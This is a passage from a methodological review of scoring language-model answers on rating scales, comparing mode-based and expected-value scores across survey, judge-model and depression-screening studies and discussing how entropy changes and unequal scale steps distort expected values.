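| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampling brought every model closer to the US average, but by such different amounts that their order changed. When the models answered with only a number, Qwen was closest under greedy decoding and EuroLLM was by far the most distant. Under sampling, Mistral was closest, EuroLLM was second, and Qwen was last by only 0.001. When the models reasoned before answering, switching from greedy decoding to sampling moved Mistral from third place to first and EuroLLM from second place to last.

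For Mistral, the difference is large enough to reverse a substantive conclusion. Libovický compares the model's distances with those between human populations, which are 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, up to 0.024 between Western countries, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When Mistral reasons before answering, its distance is 0.022 if he samples its answers, which is typical of two Western countries, but 0.188 if he decodes greedily, which is more than two and a half times the distance between Germany and Iran. On a scale from 1 to 10, these two distances correspond to typical (root-mean-square) gaps of about 1.3 and 3.9 points.

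The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using the mean instead of the mode, though. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one session, so its earlier answers were part of the prompt for the later ones. Greedy and sampled runs therefore differ in their prompts as well as in how they pick each answer. When a model reasons before answering, its greedy answer also depends on a single line of argument, which may not lead to the answer it would give most often. The sampled runs used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so the average of the sampled answers estimates the mean of a sharpened distribution.

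The experiment shows that running a model once with greedy decoding can lead to a different conclusion from sampling it many times. Libovický compared two ways of generating answers, so it is still unknown how much of the difference would remain if both scores were calculated from the same option probabilities.

A shorter distance is also not necessarily more accurate. National averages seldom lie at the ends of a scale, and averaging a model's samples also pulls its score away from the ends. Suppose the national average is 5.5 and a model answers 10 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45. The argmax score is 10, which misses the average by 4.5 points. The expected value is 5.95, which misses by 0.45, even though the model never gives a moderate answer.

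The results on Libovický's other measures are less clear. In his table, sampling reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's answers and the respondents' in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt. The exception is LLaMA with bare numbers, where the divergence rises from 1.71 to 2.99. In the text, however, he writes that sampling often produces the higher values.

Libovický also compared how answers to different questions correlate with each other, across people for the survey and across sampled runs for the models. On this measure, Mistral's sampled answers after reasoning were 1.62 away from the US data, while the human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 away from each other. So although Mistral's average answers were close to those of Americans, its answers correlated with each other differently. A single greedy run couldn't have revealed this, because measuring the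 correlations requires multiple runs. He recommends having models reason before answering, taking dozens of samples, and using several measures of agreement.

### Where the scorers agreed

Contreras planned to score answers from log-probabilities but used repeated sampling as the main method instead, because sampling works for every model. The change probably had little effect on the results, since both scores estimate the same mean and agreed almost perfectly in the 25-model questionnaire study.

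Neither of these scores is an argmax score, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mode would have produced the same five traits or the same order of models. The mode could have given different results, because Contreras reports that answers to every item varied within every model, and an argmax score would have discarded some of that variation. The format of the items did affect the order. When he used four-option scenarios instead of agree-or-disagree statements to measure the same tendencies, the two orders of the models were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

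*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does include the mode in its comparison. A generic is a statement about a kind, such as "Lions have manes", which people accept even though many lions have none. Six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered seven questions about each of 582 generics, including how acceptable the sentence is, from −3 to 3, and how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. Abassy and colleagues recorded the rating the model wrote under greedy decoding, the most probable rating (the mode) and the expected rating.

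The written and expected ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. The written rating was the most probable one for 58% to 99% of the items. The two can differ even under greedy decoding because some numbers take several tokens, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable number. For some models, the prompts for the written and probability-based measurements also differed slightly.

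Written and expected ratings agreed most closely in Qwen3-8B, where they correlated at 0.97 or higher. Qwen wrote its most probable rating for at least 95% of the items on every question. Agreement was weaker in OLMo-3-7B. When the question was whether a sentence claims more than is warranted, OLMo's written and expected ratings correlated at only 0.77, so about 40% of the variance in one was unrelated to the other. Technical differences can't explain this result, because OLMo wrote its most probable rating for 97% of the sentences. The ratings differed almost entirely because the mode and the mean ordered the sentences differently.

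The main conclusions about the models' internal states nevertheless stayed the same. Abassy and colleagues estimated a direction in the activations for each of six factors, such as whether the model judges a sentence to be factually accurate, once from expected ratings and once from written ones. They steered the model along each direction and measured the change in its acceptability rating. The two sets of steering effects correlated at 0.993 to 0.998 within each model, and the effect of factuality peaked at the same layer in both versions for all six models.

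Only small details changed, such as whether prevalence or cue validity had the larger effect in OLMo. Prevalence is how common a property is within a kind, and cue validity is how strongly the property distinguishes that kind from others. Cue validity had a marginally larger effect than prevalence with directions from expected ratings (1.44 against 1.42) and a smaller one with directions from written ratings (1.35 against 1.58).

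However, this test varied only the scores used to find the directions. Both versions measured the outcome as the change in expected acceptability. Written ratings of several hundred sentences can be good enough to locate a direction, because errors on individual sentences largely average out. An argmax score of the outcome could still have missed many of the smaller effects, such as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering along factuality raised the expected rating by only 0.72 points per unit of push.

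The same paper contains a result that finer scores might have changed. When people judge generics, prevalence matters less if the property is highly distinctive, which is why they accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do. Abassy and colleagues looked for this interaction in the models' written ratings of the 582 generics. None of the six smaller models showed a statistically significant interaction, but three models did when the researchers replaced each model's ratings of prevalence and cue validity with averages over all six.

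They suggest that noise in the single whole-number ratings had obscured the pattern. Expected ratings might have revealed it too, although they keep the errors specific to each model, which averaging over models removes.

These results suggest that the mode and the mean agree best when a model puts most of its probability on one answer. The choice between them matters less when an analysis relies on the order of hundreds of items than when it depends on a small change in the average. Even highly correlated ratings can differ in level. If every expected rating were 80% of the written one on a scale from −3 to 3, the correlation would be perfect, but the average expected rating would be a fifth closer to zero.

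### Changes caused by personas

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested how far a model's score moves when the prompt gives it a different character to play. They had 15 models play 100 personas each and answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. They measured moral susceptibility as the standard deviation of a model's mean ratings across personas, averaged over the items. They measured moral robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers to the same item by the same persona.

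The main results used ten samples of each answer at temperature 0.1, which is close to argmax scoring. An option with a logit margin of 0.5 over its rival is about 1.6 times as probable at temperature 1 but about 150 times as probable at temperature 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, had an average standard deviation of only about 0.009. This would happen if one of the ten answers differed from the others by one point in 3% of cases and all ten were identical in the rest.

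For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also calculated the means and variances from log-probabilities, so they could vary the temperature without collecting new answers. As a check, they drew 50 samples for each item and persona from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the results agreed well with the calculated ones. Robustness fell steeply as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed more moderately. The five models ranked in the same order of robustness throughout the temperature range.

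Varying the temperature in this way comes close to comparing the mode with the mean. The measured levels depended on the temperature, but the ranking by robustness did not. The ranking by susceptibility may not be as stable, because the 15 models differed much less on it. The highest susceptibility score was only 1.6 times the lowest, while the highest robustness score was about 33 times the lowest. Costa and colleagues couldn't have measured robustness with a pure argmax score. Argmax gives the same answer every time, so the standard deviation would be zero and the robustness infinite.

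For the Political Compass Test, *Navigating the digital spectrum* replaces greedy answers with expected positions. It presents the test in 300 different configurations of language, wording, answer format and other features, and divides the total variance of a model's position into two parts:

total variance = average variance of the position within a configuration + variance of the expected position across configurations

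The first part reflects how undecided the model is when the prompt stays the same, and the second reflects how sensitive it is to changes in the prompt. Greedy decoding would make the first part zero, and near ties could inflate the second. For example, the two extreme answers to an economic proposition are on average 1.11 points apart on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. If a model split its probability almost evenly between those two answers, and a new wording lowered the probability of one from 0.51 to 0.49, the argmax position would jump by 1.11 points, while the expected position would move by about 0.02.

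The study found that instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly influenced the measured positions. The main positions come from expected values, so it is possible but not demonstrated that greedy scores would have made these effects larger or changed which of them mattered most.

The study also used personas to steer models toward each corner of the compass. The personas had more distinct effects in larger models, but the authoritarian-left persona failed to move most models toward the authoritarian end. Pinning is an unlikely explanation for this failure because the study measured expected positions. With argmax scores, pinning would remain a possible explanation, as in the steering experiment with the extraverted character.

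Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used expected values to score Gemma 4 12B and sampled answers to score four Claude models. The models simulated respondents with personas, who rated a doctor's motives for reporting or not reporting a colleague's fraud. When the doctor reported the fraud, all five models rated him as more concerned for others than human participants did. The difference was 0.87 to 1.16 points on a six-point scale for Gemma and 0.59 to 1.59 points for the Claude models.

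Mixing the scores this way is reasonable if the temperatures match. Argmax ratings would not have been interchangeable with these scores, and could have widened or narrowed the gap between the models and the human averages.

### Changes caused by training

Argmax scoring can detect the effects of training when they are large enough. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all expressed the same belief about oneself, one of six that included being incapable and being lovable. To test whether the belief had spread, they used a questionnaire with 96 situations and six replies to each, one for every belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's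 choice.

The main results concern 60 situations on topics that the training hadn't covered, such as coping and attention. Before training, models chose the belief in question 16.7% of the time, which is one in six because the figure averages over all six beliefs. After training, the share was 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points higher, depending on the model, a net gain of about 9 to 14 of the 60 situations.

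Pinning clearly didn't hide the effect, but the size of the shift still depends on the starting margins, as in the ten-item tests described earlier. The shift therefore shows that the training changed the models' preferences among the replies, but it doesn't measure how strong the new preferences are.

A shift in choices may also have little to do with the belief. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events, and the models then chose replies expressing the belief of being worthy 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points more often. Training on reactions that expressed that belief raised the share by only a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. The neutral training was needed to separate the two effects, and would also have been needed with expected-value scoring.

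Wu and colleagues used a continuous measure in one analysis. For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the change in the weight of the reply expressing the trained belief with how much more closely that reply resembled the training text than the other five replies did. This difference in resemblance explained only 6.5% of the variation in the weight change. Similar wording didn't fully explain the shift in choices either, since the third of items with the smallest advantage in resemblance still shifted by 15 points. The two measures support the same conclusion about wording, but the main shifts reported for the ten models are based on counts of choices.

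One of those results could plausibly change under a probability-weighted score. For five of the six beliefs, training raised choices of the trained belief more than choices of any other. The exception was training on the belief of being unlovable, which raised "worthless" replies by 13.7 points and "unlovable" replies by 9.5. If "unlovable" replies often came a close second, their average probability could have risen at least as much as that of "worthless" replies, because the count includes only the top choice. The similarity of the replies may also have contributed, since the clinicians who checked the questionnaire confused these two negative beliefs most often.

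## Which scorer agrees better with an outside criterion?

When two scorers disagree about a trait such as a model's extraversion, there is no agreed true value to check them against. But models also rate product reviews, news summaries and interviews with patients, and people have rated many of these too. Researchers can use the human ratings as an outside criterion, although which scorer comes closer depends on how they measure closeness.

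### The best score depends on the error

Suppose the option distribution is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each rating turns out to be correct. If a model gives each of a hundred reviews a probability of 0.4 for five stars, about forty of them really have five stars. If the researcher reports a score of a, then

expected squared error = Σ pₖ · (k − a)² = variance + (mean − a)²

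The variance doesn't depend on a, so the mean minimises the squared error. A small increase in a raises the absolute error for true ratings below a and lowers it for those above. These effects balance when half the probability lies on each side, so the median minimises the absolute error. The chance that a differs from the true rating is 1 − pₐ, which is smallest at the mode.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, applied this standard result to language models. Their example is the review "This keybord is suitable for fast typers", to which a model gives one star with probability 0.3, three stars with probability 0.3 and five stars with probability 0.4. The expected errors are:

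| Score | Chance of an inexact answer | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 5 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Median, 3 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Mean, 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mode is exactly right most often, but its errors are large. It is a sensible choice if mistaking a one-star review for a five-star review is no worse than mistaking a four-star review for one. *RELISH* (2026) lists this insensitivity to numerical distance as a weakness of ordinary decoding. The mean is also the best score for ranking texts, if the penalty for reversing two texts is the difference between their true ratings.

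Lukasik and colleagues tested these rules on PaLM-2 models of three sizes, using 16 sampled answers per item. On sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity, the mean had a lower root-mean-square error than greedy decoding, 1.028 against 1.078 for the smallest model and 0.610 against 0.628 for the largest. On Amazon reviews, the median reduced the absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. Ranking improved more. For the largest model, a version of AUC that gives more weight to pairs with very different ratings rose from 0.905 to 0.961.

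The researchers computed these means and medians after reweighting the samples to an effective temperature of ¼, which amounts to raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling. This moves the mean toward the mode, so the keyboard review would get 3.84 instead of 3.2. Perfectly calibrated probabilities wouldn't need this adjustment, except to offset noise in the samples.

In a further test with FLAN-T5 models, they calculated the mean from the probabilities of 11 evenly spaced ratings, which comes closest to an expected-value score. Using the mean instead of the mode reduced the error from 2.102 to 1.551 for the smallest model and from 0.675 to 0.640 for the middle one, but increased it from 0.713 to 0.741 for the largest. So the mean can do worse than the mode, even on squared error, if the probabilities are inaccurate. *TRACT* (2025) gives a similar warning about models fine-tuned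 with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy rewards probability on the correct token regardless of how far the other numbers are from the correct one.

### Mean and mode in judge models

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two scorers with human preferences on 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. A scorer got one point for ranking the preferred reply higher and half a point for a tie. Four judge models rated each reply separately from 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, or just named the better one. They used each method with and without writing out their reasoning first.

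The paper reports that the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. That number seems to count the four parts of RewardBench and its overall score. Replacing the overall score with MT-Bench gives 88 wins for the mean, 30 for the mode and 2 ties. When the judges rated replies separately, which is most like answering a questionnaire item, the mean won 33 of 40 cases. These are the overall RewardBench accuracies for separate ratings:

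| Judge model | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama gave both replies the same most probable rating in 35% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the preferred reply in 69% of those. A tie earns half a point, so breaking these ties added 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points, out of a gap of 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. When the most probable ratings differed, the two scorers were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues showed in *TrustJudge* that argmax gives different distributions the same score.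 Here, the differences it discarded carried information about which reply people preferred.

Ties are common in other judge models too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B rated the preferred response strictly higher on a five-point scale in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

For trait scores, breaking ties with the mean helps more when a researcher tests one model before and after training, because every pinned item is then a tie. It may help less when a researcher ranks different models, because two models will rarely tie on an average over dozens of items.

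Thirteen of the mode's 30 wins came from Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench on which the three smaller judges were right in only 36% to 59% of pairs. In 12 of those 13 cases, the mean's accuracy was 50% or lower. If a judge tends to favour the wrong reply, measuring its preferences more finely reduces its accuracy, because it breaks ties that would have earned half a point each. Mistral, for example, got 51.0% by the mode and 39.3% by the mean when it named the better reply after reasoning.

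The 40 cases in which judges named the better reply are weaker evidence for the mean, because the scorers also differed in how they combined results from the two reply orders. The researchers asked each question twice, with the replies in both orders. For the mean, they averaged the two option distributions before scoring, but for the mode they scored each answer and then combined the scores. In a later test with Llama and three options (better, worse or equal), averaging the distributions first raised the mode's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, almost the same as the mean's 73.2%.

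Written reasoning usually made separate ratings less accurate. Dropping it raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 percentage points on average and that of the mode by 1.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to reasoning narrowing the distribution of ratings. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings for RewardBench was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. A judge that reasons first has already written one assessment of the reply when it gives its rating, so the probabilities no longer reflect the other assessments it could have written. Averaging over many separately written assessments might restore some of the spread, but the researchers used only one per reply.

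Reasoning still helped smaller judges pick the better reply, since a wider distribution is no advantage if the judge can't do the task. With mean scoring on MT-Bench, Prometheus was right in 75.4% of pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without it.

### Overconfident and lopsided ratings

Zawistowski (2024), in *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, tried scoring with the mean on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that people had rated for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency. The models chose a letter from A to E, standing for 1 to 5. At temperatures up to 1, they gave nearly all the probability to one letter, so the mean was almost the same as the mode. Zawistowski therefore flattened the distributions with a temperature of 10 before taking the mean.

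With Mistral 7B, the correlation between the model's relevance scores and the human ratings rose from 0.064 under greedy decoding to 0.284. With the larger Mixtral 8x7B, the correlation rose from 0.457 to 0.555. The flattened mean can improve the order of the summaries, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the rating. For example, if E's logit is 8 higher than that of every other letter, the expected value is 4.997 at temperature 1 but 3.39 at temperature 10.

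Part of the improvement also seems to come from correcting a bias toward certain positions in the list of options. When Zawistowski averaged Mistral's relevance scores over two prompts, one with the letters in the usual order and one with them reversed, the greedy score's correlation rose from 0.064 to 0.245, while the flattened mean's correlation rose only from 0.284 to 0.295. Averaging the greedy answers therefore closed much of the gap without using the probabilities, though it also allows half points, which break some ties.

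Lukasik and colleagues sharpened the probabilities and Zawistowski flattened them, and both changes improved agreement with human ratings. These results don't conflict, because the two studies used different models and measures. But the results do show that the probabilities at temperature 1 aren't necessarily the best guide to a human rating.

A model can also tend to give a particular number regardless of what it is rating. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025), Llama and Qwen models rated the coherence of SummEval summaries on five-point scales that started at 0, 1, 2 or 3. On the 2–6 scale, the greedy ratings of two Llama models clustered on 4, and those of two Qwen models clustered on 2. Relabelling the scale also changed how well the models ranked the summaries. Llama-3.1-8B's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.257 on the 2–6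 scale and 0.426 on the 3–7 scale.

To correct the bias, Fujinuma subtracted a weighted version of a smaller related model's log-probabilities, assuming that both models share the same bias. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the average rank correlation over the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438. The main experiments compare this correction with greedy decoding, not with the mean. The mean would probably separate some of the summaries that all got a 4, but it wouldn't remove the bias, because if a model's logit for 4 is too high on every summary, the mean is also pulled toward 4.

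In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate the quality of 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, based on their titles and abstracts. The UK's research assessors had destroyed their scores for individual articles, so the criterion was the average score of the department that submitted each article. Ratings weighted by their token probabilities correlated more strongly with this criterion than the most probable ratings did.

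The result was the opposite when Thelwall and Yang asked the model to state a percentage for each rating. Taking the rating with the highest percentage worked better than the weighted average, although both did worse than the standard prompt. More than half of the replies gave the same four percentages (10, 20, 40 and 30) regardless of the article. Probabilities that hardly vary between items can't help tell them apart, and averaging them in can make the score worse.

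### How many decisions the scoring rule changes

Even if the mean is more accurate, the choice of scorer may matter less than other choices in the same study. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, measured the effects of several such choices together. The data were 189 interviews that a virtual interviewer had conducted with adults. Before the interview, each participant completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that rates eight symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 or more out of 24 is a positive screen.

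Eleven open models read the transcripts and estimated these ratings. Lin combined each model with five wordings of the task, two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation), four ways of answering (digits, letters, reversed letters or a single overall total) and two scoring rules (expected value and mode). Each of the 880 combinations is a "rater". Comparing raters that differ in only one choice shows how many screening decisions that choice changes. The table gives the median percentage of participants whose decision changed, with the range for the middle half of comparisons in brackets. The last column comes from 86 new interviews.

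| Choice changed | 189 interviews | 86 new interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mode instead of expected value | 4% (1–8) | 3% (1–8) |
| Asking the model to rate as a psychiatrist | 7% (2–13) | 6% (2–12) |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% (5–25) | 12% (5–22) |
| Order of answer letters reversed | 20% (7–55) | 26% (6–49) |
| Rating unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% (8–35) | 23% (9–36) |
| A different model | 35% (17–63) | 35% (15–60) |

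Switching the scoring rule typically changed the decision for seven or eight of the 189 participants. This was the smallest effect of any choice Lin tested, roughly a ninth of the effect of using a different model. But a yes-or-no decision changes only when a total crosses 10, so the totals may have differed more than these counts suggest. Lin reports no separate accuracy for the two rules, so we can't tell which was right more often. Neither rule is designed for this yes-or-no decision. If missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule is to flag a participant when the probability of a total of at least 10 exceeds one half.

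In one version of the questions, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and in the other the order was reversed. This change has no clinical meaning, but with the same transcripts it moved the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. Expected-value scoring doesn't solve this. When Lin used only expected-value scores and had every rater flag the same number of people, reversing the letters still changed the decision for 21% of participants.

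Lin's study does contain an indirect hint that mode scores are less accurate. Lin wanted to choose a good rater for each model without knowing the participants' true scores, and did so by picking the one whose totals agreed best across the five wordings. In the new interviews, the chosen rater had a higher AUC than the model's median rater for 9 of the 11 models. (AUC here is the chance that a participant with a positive screen gets a higher score than one without.)

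This comparison favored the selection rule, because Lin had allowed it to choose only among expected-value raters, while the median also included mode raters. Compared with the median expected-value rater, the chosen raters did better for 8 models, with an average AUC gain of 0.035. Part of the apparent benefit had therefore come from excluding mode scores, which suggests that mode scores ranked participants somewhat less well, though a change from 9 models to 8 is weak evidence. Most of the remaining gain came from avoiding raters that answered in letters. Compared with the median expected-value rater that answered in digits, the chosen raters did better for only 6 models and had a slightly lower average AUC.

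Raters that ranked people well also didn't always get their level of depression right. Typical raters based on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80, but in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had positive screens, the Qwen rater would flag 24 people and the Mistral rater 80. The difference comes mainly from how far each rater overestimates depression on average, an error that probability-weighted scoring doesn't remove. Adjusting the thresholds with the questionnaire results of 40 participants raised the average accuracy of raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 from 61% to 75%.

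### From rating others to measuring the model itself

All these comparisons favour the mean when a study needs to rank texts or people and the probabilities carry information about them. But they don't show that the mean measures a trait of the model. When a model rates a review, the option probabilities can represent its uncertainty about the review's actual star rating. The mean is then a good guess at that rating, and researchers can check it. However, nobody has correct answers for a model's response to "I am the life of the party". It is unclear what calibration would mean there, so the proof that the mean minimises squared error doesn't apply.

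The spread of the distribution may also have a different meaning. A probability of 0.6 on "agree" and 0.4 on "disagree" could reflect a moderate tendency, two different habits that appear in different conversations, or an ambiguous statement. Averaging is reasonable for a moderate tendency, but it hides the two separate habits and turns the ambiguity into a trait score. The judge-model experiments don't distinguish these cases, because they test only whether the average matches people's opinions of a text.

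Without an outside criterion, researchers often rely on internal consistency, or how closely the items of a scale agree with each other. In Lin's study, the median rater had a high consistency of 0.91 (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1), but raters' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy (rank correlation of 0.02 with AUC). A model can be consistent by applying one general impression to all eight symptoms, even if that impression is wrong. Agreement across wordings was a better guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.71, but Lin could establish this only because the participants had filled in the questionnaire.

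Agreement with an outside criterion doesn't establish what a score measures. Only 4% of Lin's raters produced scores that correlated significantly more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with a measure of post-traumatic stress. The two conditions were closely related in these participants, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to distinguish them. But a rater's scores could agree well with the depression scores while mostly reflecting general distress. A model's self-ratings can have the same problem, as Martorell and Bianchi found with ratings of happiness.

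## What can move the expected value when the trait has not changed?

A model's expected-value score can change because its probability has become more or less concentrated on one answer, or because the model is biased toward a particular letter or end of the scale. The score can also mislead if the steps of the scale are unequal, or if the probability is split between two distant answers. These problems can occur even when the option mass is high and the researcher reads every probability correctly. Argmax scoring has some of the same problems, but not all of them.

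### Changes in certainty

Suppose a model strongly agrees with a statement and assigns the five options probabilities of (0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.20, 0.70). Doubling the temperature takes the square root of each probability, and halving it squares each one. The results are then rescaled to sum to 1.

| Temperature | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Entropy | Argmax score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
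| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.915 | 0.20 | 5 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.250 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 5 | 3.99 |

Entropy here is a share of its maximum, so 0 means complete certainty and 1 means five equal probabilities. Doubling the temperature lowers the expected value by more than half a point. The argmax score stays at 5 because the options' ranking by probability never changes. If the distribution were completely flat, the expected value would be 3, the midpoint of the scale.

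Training can change a model's certainty in much the same way. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version always had lower entropy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, often with little change in accuracy. On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.13, while its accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7%. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a reply's first token also falls steadily during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training.

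Neither study used trait items. But if instruction tuning reduced the entropy of the item above from 0.55 to 0.20, a drop similar to Qwen's, the expected value would rise by 0.34. A researcher could then misreport the model's increased certainty as increased extraversion.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In *SocioBench* (2025), models simulated respondents to sociological surveys. In a sample of ten questions, Llama-3.3-70B concentrated its answers on a few options more than real respondents did, while Qwen3-32B tended to spread them more evenly. Two such models could have the same most probable answer to every item and still get different expected values.

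Reverse-keyed items don't correct for flattening. A model that strongly agrees with "I make friends easily" should strongly disagree with "I prefer to be alone". If its distribution on the second statement is the mirror image of the one above, the raw expected value is 1.44, which becomes 4.56 after reversal. Doubling the temperature raises the raw value to 2.01, which becomes 3.99. Both items lose 0.57 points because reversal leaves the midpoint at 3 and so preserves any pull toward it. A model low on the trait would score higher, so flattening also makes models look more alike.

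A researcher can check for flattening by comparing the distributions at matched entropy. The researcher adjusts the temperature of the new distribution until its entropy equals that of the old one, then recalculates the expected value. The next table shows this comparison for two distributions that both have an expected value of 3.99.

| | Option distribution | Entropy | Expected value | Expected value at entropy 0.55 |
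|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.010, 0.020, 0.070, 0.200, 0.700) | 0.55 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| After, flattened | (0.056, 0.079, 0.148, 0.250, 0.467) | 0.84 | 3.99 | 4.56 |
| After, shifted | (0.010, 0.040, 0.150, 0.550, 0.250) | 0.71 | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Matching the entropy removes the whole change in expected value in the flattened case but leaves most of it in the shifted case, where the model now gives "agree" a higher probability than "strongly agree". Using one temperature for the whole questionnaire is safer than using one per item, because a real shift on an item can also change that item's entropy.

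The method works for single-token answers, because raising the temperature always spreads out a fixed list of probabilities. It is less dependable for longer answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example in which raising the temperature at each token lowers the entropy of the complete text.

Training can also change a model's certainty and its favourite answer at the same time. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number and found that instruction tuning reduced entropy in every pair of base and tuned models. Different tuned models settled on different numbers, and the base models' answers didn't predict which. Adjusting the temperature can't undo such a change. Matching entropies also can't establish whether certainty is part of the trait. Someone who sees a hesitant "strongly agree" as weaker agreement would count a flatter distribution as a real change in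 the trait.

### Unequal steps

The expected value also depends on the numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose model A has the distribution (0, 0, 0.10, 0.80, 0.10) and model B has (0, 0, 0.50, 0.10, 0.40). With the usual values of 1 to 5, A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.9. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is twice as large as the others, "strongly agree" should be worth 6. A then scores 4.1 and B scores 4.3, so the order reverses. Argmax trait scores also depend on the spacing between values, since they average item values.

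We have little reason to expect the steps between answer options to be equal. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews experiments in which people interpreted the same words differently depending on the numbers beside them. For example, when researchers labelled a seven-point scale −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7, people's answers moved toward the positive end.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether averaging such answers is acceptable. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three leading journals that mentioned Likert scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data (answers with an order but no known distances between them) treated the answers as ordinary numbers. They showed that treating ordinal data this way can produce differences where none exist, hide real ones or reverse them.

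Their explanation assumes that each answer comes from a hidden, continuous level of agreement, with four thresholds dividing the hidden scale into five answers. If the hidden levels follow a normal distribution, the average answer depends on their spread as well as their mean. For example, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and a hidden mean of 4.5, the average answer is 4.32 when the standard deviation is 1 and 3.97 when it is 2. The average falls because a wider spread produces more low answers, while levels above the top threshold still score only 5. The most probable answer is 5 in both cases. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows the same kind of false alarm in two groups that have equal hidden means but very different average answers.

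The best-known defence of averaging is a 2010 review by Geoff Norman, a researcher in medical education. He used real and simulated data to argue that tests based on means work well with Likert answers and are generally more robust than tests based on ranks. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* endorses his review. Other defenders concede that a single item is ordinal but argue that a total over many items is close to a true numerical scale. Liddell and Kruschke reject this argument because averaging over several items did not reduce the errors in their demonstrations.

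The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a test can reliably detect a difference in average answers even if that difference misrepresents the hidden levels. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position, recommending that researchers examine the assumptions of each analysis instead of ruling out methods by type of scale. For language models, the doubtful assumption is that the spread stays the same. Instruction tuning often changes the spread of a model's answers, and Liddell and Kruschke's objection is strongest when it does.

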